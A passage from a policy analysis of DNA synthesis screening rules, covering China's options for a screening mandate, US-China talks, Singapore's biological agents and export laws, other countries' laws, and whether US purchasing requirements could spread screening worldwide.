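The concern about customer lists is reasonable, but it does not show that China needs an entirely separate system. Comparing a sequence with known pathogens is a different task from checking a name against a sanctions list, so a provider could use foreign software for the first and Chinese rules for the second. It could run IBBIS's free software on its own computers without sending its orders abroad.

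A national platform would also give officials far more information than the EU proposal would, because it would routinely collect data on orders instead of leaving the records with sellers. Wang and colleagues consider this a benefit because analysts could study how risks develop. A pharmaceutical company that wants to keep an unpatented design secret might object.

The proposal leaves most legal questions open, including the minimum sequence length, the penalties, and which ministry would run the system. Wang and colleagues also want China to help write international standards, which could limit the differences between a Chinese system and foreign ones.

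### How quickly China could impose a duty

China would probably not need a new law to require synthesis screening. Ministries could use the risk directories in Article 36 or the control lists in Article 39, or write a measure based on the general duty in Article 35. Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* predicted that individual ministries would issue more detailed guidance of this kind.

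Recent rules show how fast the government can move once it has decided to act. It published the unified export control list on 15 November 2024 and put it into force 16 days later. Xinhua's *China issues revised rules on management of human genetic resources* (2026) reported that the National Health Commission revised its detailed rules on human genetic resources, such as tissue samples and their genetic data, in November 2026. Those rules do not cover synthesis, but they show that a ministry can update binding biotechnology requirements without waiting for the legislature.

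Both examples are imperfect guides to a screening duty, because the export list mostly rearranged existing controls and the genetic resources rules revised a 2023 document. A screening duty would be new to most of the companies it covered, and someone would first have to write the list of sequences to screen for.

A binding screening requirement would also need an agency to take charge of it. Article 36 divides responsibility between three departments, while the Ministry of Commerce handles exports, the customs administration the border, and the internet regulator data leaving the country. Responsibilities also change. The 2020 law gave approvals for human genetic resources to the science department, but the 2026 rules assign them to the National Health Commission. The law provides for a national coordination mechanism, yet the Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape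 in China* (2026) still lists coherence across ministries among the areas that need work.

Industrial policy could slow a mandate too. Zhang describes the industry's profit margins as very low and reports worries about the economic effect of compulsory screening. Wang and van der Kley write in *PRC Fears Dependence on US-led Core Biotech Tools* that the government is trying to reduce China's dependence on foreign biotechnology tools, including high-quality DNA assembly kits. Officials who want more domestic suppliers may hesitate to raise those suppliers' costs.

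The same policy could also favour screening. Wang and colleagues present their platform as digital infrastructure for biotechnology, which suits a government that wants to replace foreign tools with Chinese ones.

China could therefore probably move from a decision to a binding rule faster than the EU. There is little public sign that the government has made such a decision, though ministries may do much of their preparatory work before publishing anything. As a modest first step, the government could require providers to apply their export checks to domestic orders. Companies that sell abroad already know how to do this, but those that sell only within China would have to develop the checks from scratch.

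### Talks with the United States

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, indicated that the two countries would start talking about AI safety, including how to prevent terrorists from misusing AI. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, reported this in June and argued that biosecurity should be high on the agenda, though the governments had not announced that it would be.

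The talks have since advanced, at least on AI. Axios reported that the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. There is no sign that either government has made a commitment on DNA synthesis.

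ChinaTalk proposes that each country require its own providers to screen orders and then publish evidence of progress. The two governments would begin with a minimal common standard for which orders to screen, how long a sequence must be to require screening, and what providers must ask customers. They could later exchange totals, such as the number of orders screened or sent for human review. Neither country would have to trust the other first, because each has its own reasons to prevent a pandemic.

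Choosing how to measure China's progress on screening would be difficult. ChinaTalk notes that the share of providers that screen is easy to report, but many small companies can distort it. Companies may not want to disclose figures on orders. Because China has many providers and a comparatively small market, the two measures could give very different results.

ChinaTalk argues that neither country has strong reasons to oppose screening. The Tianjin paper suggests that China might resist a common standard that included American lists of restricted customers, because it would confirm the fear that screening is a way to enforce US export law. An agreement that covered only sequences and let each country decide which customers to trust would be easier for Beijing to accept.

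## Singapore and other countries

Like China, Singapore regulates genes from dangerous viruses more tightly when they are exported than when they stay in the country. No Singapore law requires providers to screen orders, and there is no sign that the government plans to introduce one.

### Singapore's three sets of rules

Singapore's Biological Agents and Toxins Act governs dangerous biological material. It applies to people who run laboratories or who import, transfer or transport listed agents. Laboratory operators must appoint a biosafety committee and a coordinator, and nobody may use biological agents for non-peaceful purposes, according to the Asian Development Bank's *Biological Agents and Toxins Act 2005 (Singapore)*.

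Singapore's *Biological Agents and Toxins Act 2005* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2005) defines a biological agent as a micro-organism, or any component of one, that can cause death, disease or another malfunction in a human. A complete viral genome that could start an infection might meet this definition, but a single viral gene usually cannot make anyone ill by itself.

However, most of the Act's controls apply only to agents named in its schedules, and Alexanian and colleagues found no nucleic acids listed there. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, likewise found that the Act lists only natural pathogens. The Act does not cover toxin genes either, because it defines a toxin as a poisonous substance "produced and extracted from" a micro-organism.

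Singapore's Ministry of Health requires a permit to import many of the scheduled agents and toxins (*Change of Harmonised System (HS) Code for Import and Transhipment Declaration*, 2026). A laboratory that buys a viral gene from a foreign provider probably needs no such permit, whether or not the provider screened the order.

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers synthetic genetic material, but it binds exporters. Singapore follows the Australia Group's list, including the entry on genetic elements, although it is not a member of the group. Exporters in Singapore therefore have to examine their sequences, as EU exporters do. Singapore's list also includes the EU's entry for automated DNA synthesisers.

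Singapore's rules on genetic modification bind laboratories and, like Germany's, concern what they do with DNA after it arrives. According to the Ministry of Health's *Genetically modified organisms*, an organism derived from certain scheduled agents, or similar to them, falls under the same controls as the agent itself. Lower-risk agents in the Fourth Schedule normally need no approval for possession or use, but a modified version may need it if the change increases the risk. The ministry advises laboratories to consult the Genetic Modification Advisory Committee if unsure.

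### What Singapore's experts propose

Berman found that only the United States and the United Kingdom had issued official screening guidance. Singapore does not appear to have issued any since, or to have consulted on or announced a screening duty.

The debate is mostly among researchers. The Asia Centre for Health Security, where Berman works, is studying how Asian countries regulate DNA synthesis screening. On its project page, *The Gene Synthesis Regulatory Landscape in Asia*, the centre invites researchers to write country case studies and says it will make recommendations for new or revised laws.

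Berman argues that countries with established or growing biotechnology industries should require screening without waiting for others. Those that already have biosecurity laws would often need only targeted amendments. Singapore's obvious amendment would be to copy the export list's wording on genetic elements into the schedules of the Biological Agents and Toxins Act. Another model is France's domestic list, which, according to Alexanian and colleagues, covers any sequence from a listed virus that is longer than 800 base pairs or codes for more than 75% of a viral protein.

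Adding genes to the schedules would cause a practical problem, though. The Act bans sending scheduled agents by mail or public transport, according to the Singapore Ministry of Health's summary. The ban makes sense for a live virus but not for a small tube of DNA, so Singapore would need to write an exception.

The amendment would also control who may hold a listed gene, but would not specify how providers should check orders. Berman proposes that only government-approved users receive listed sequences, as some countries already require for listed pathogens, and that governments issue technical guidance on checking orders or refer to foreign or international standards. Berman does not want every DNA customer to need a licence, because that would severely restrict the market.

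ISO 20688-2 is an attractive basis for binding rules, but it would need some changes. It only recommends that producers use a sequence screening mechanism, and it covers DNA but not RNA. Berman points out that many viruses of concern are RNA-based.

Another Singapore institute, the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS 2025), recommends that Southeast Asian countries set up national control lists, inventories of dangerous agents and a national or regional network for supply chain security. Control lists are a sensible first step for countries such as Laos and Myanmar, where Berman found little or no biosecurity regulation. Singapore already has lists, so it might gain more from the network, especially if providers could use it to warn one another about suspicious customers.

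### Laws in South Korea, Canada and South Africa

None of the other countries below clearly requires providers to screen, but each has a law that could provide a basis for such a requirement or that already covers some synthetic DNA.

| Country | Law | Stage | Main duty relevant to a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Synthetic Biology Promotion Act | In force since 23 April 2026 | No screening duty reported |
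| Canada | Human Pathogens and Toxins Act | In force | A licence for controlled pathogens and toxins, with unclear coverage of synthetic DNA |
| South Africa | Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act | In force, with a control notice from June 2024 | Declare the transport of listed genetic material |

South Korea's Act is mainly industrial policy. The Korea Times' *Korea enacts sweeping law to fast-track bioengineering* (2026) describes it as a way to turn research into commercial products faster. The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Launch of Synthetic Biology as a National Strategy* reported that the draft enforcement decree also set out safety management standards. Digital Today reported that the science ministry planned to publish research guidelines in 2026 to prevent harmful effects and ethical problems.

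Those guidelines would be a good place to tell researchers to buy only from providers that screen. Like Singapore, South Korea covers genetic elements in its export list but not in its domestic lists of dangerous agents.

Canada is harder to classify. Berman lists it among the countries that have updated their laws to cover synthetic genes. A chapter by Alexanian and colleagues, including Berman, found that the Canadian definitions seem broad enough to include synthetic nucleic acids but that the control lists do not name any. Both accounts can be right if Berman was referring to the definitions. A provider would still have to work out whether a particular gene needs a licence, and Canada has no screening guidance.

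South Africa has the clearest domestic rule of the three. Its control list includes genetic elements associated with the ability of listed organisms to cause disease, and it applies to both exports and transport within the country. Anyone who transports listed material must make a declaration to a national non-proliferation council. A provider delivering a listed gene from Cape Town to Johannesburg therefore has a reason to check the sequence, unlike a provider making a local delivery in Singapore. The declaration requirement does not oblige the provider to assess the customer.

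Australia, Japan and India also control exports of genetic elements but leave nucleic acids off their main domestic lists. In a 2018 paper for a Biological Weapons Convention meeting, Australia suggested that careful regulation of materials, including the distribution of synthetic DNA, might help manage the risks of synthetic biology. Like Canada's law, Switzerland's rules on contained use and worker protection have broad definitions but list no nucleic acids.

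### Whether American buyers could spread screening

Few countries seem likely to pass their own laws, so one alternative is to rely on the buying power of a large market. Hopkins estimates that US buyers make 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Any provider that wants to sell to them would have to meet US screening requirements, wherever it is based. Hopkins concludes that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

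Hopkins also expects American purchasing rules to encourage providers to adopt ISO 20688-2, since one recognised certificate could serve several markets. Trade agreements could then commit governments to accept each other's certificates.

Berman supports using market power in this way and cites the EU's data protection law, which changed how companies around the world handle data. The proposed EU Biotech Act could have a similar effect, because it would also bind foreign companies selling into the EU.

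Some evidence suggests that providers respond to conditions placed on their customers. Eurofins Genomics, which supplies DNA from Kentucky, wrote to its customers about the 2024 American framework, warning that screening of short strands would become stricter. Hopkins also notes that large Chinese providers such as BGI and Tsingke have joined the international consortium and attest that they screen. But BGI's synthesis company joined years before the American funding condition existed, so that condition cannot be why it joined.

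The estimate of half of global orders seems too high for the current US policy, which covers only federally funded buyers. Berman cites an estimate that these buyers make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA. If they also account for three-quarters of US spending, the policy directly covers about 23–30% of world purchases. Their share of spending could be lower, because pharmaceutical companies are major buyers and often use their own money. A law covering the whole US market would raise the direct share to 30–40%. In either case, coverage would reach half only if providers chose to screen other customers too.

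### Providers that do not need American customers

No public count of providers that sell to the United States appears to exist. The large international companies sell there, and many of them already screened. Small companies with local customers are the harder cases.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that only 69 of the more than 700 providers on IBBIS's world map have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without advertising it.

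Access to the American market would not give every Indian company a reason to screen domestic orders. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* counts 31 companies there that make nucleic acids to order, behind only the United States with 111 and China with 77. India has export controls, but it does not require companies to screen sequences or customers for domestic sales. A company that sells only to Indian laboratories has nothing to gain from American approval. One that sells to both markets could apply a lower standard at home, as the Chinese companies in the Tianjin survey did.

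*Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* reports that many African laboratories rely on foreign suppliers and therefore on those suppliers' own screening policies. Zakaria and colleagues recount that researchers interviewed by IBBIS in 15 African countries said their providers did little or no screening. The interviews predate the new American policy, but they suggest that international suppliers do not automatically extend good practice to every market.

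Zakaria and colleagues warn that the cost advantage of not screening could entrench a two-tier market, in which the cheaper providers also attract customers whom other providers would question. American requirements could widen the gap if small providers find them too demanding and give up on the US market.

For this reason, Zakaria and colleagues want governments to start with basic sequence checks, simple identity checks and record-keeping, and to raise the standard over time. This seems better for a new national law than copying the American rules in full. Providers that have never screened would learn to catch the clearest risks first, although their checks would initially miss some dangerous orders that a more advanced system would flag.

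Joining a recognised scheme does not guarantee good screening either. In the MIT test with fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 12 of the 13 consortium members shipped what the researchers ordered. The new American policy may improve on this by requiring verified software, but a foreign government that relied on it would have little control over how well it worked. That government could not inspect a provider under American purchasing rules, and a provider that met them would not necessarily have to report a suspicious customer to the local police. The American government could also relax the rules at any time.

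Market access seems to work better as a supplement to national law than as a replacement for it. Singapore's market is too small for it to set terms for the world's providers, but its public research funders could require laboratories to buy only from companies that the United States has approved. That would cover many imports without Singapore having to build its own certification system. Singapore would still need legislation to cover private buyers and laboratories' own benchtop synthesisers.
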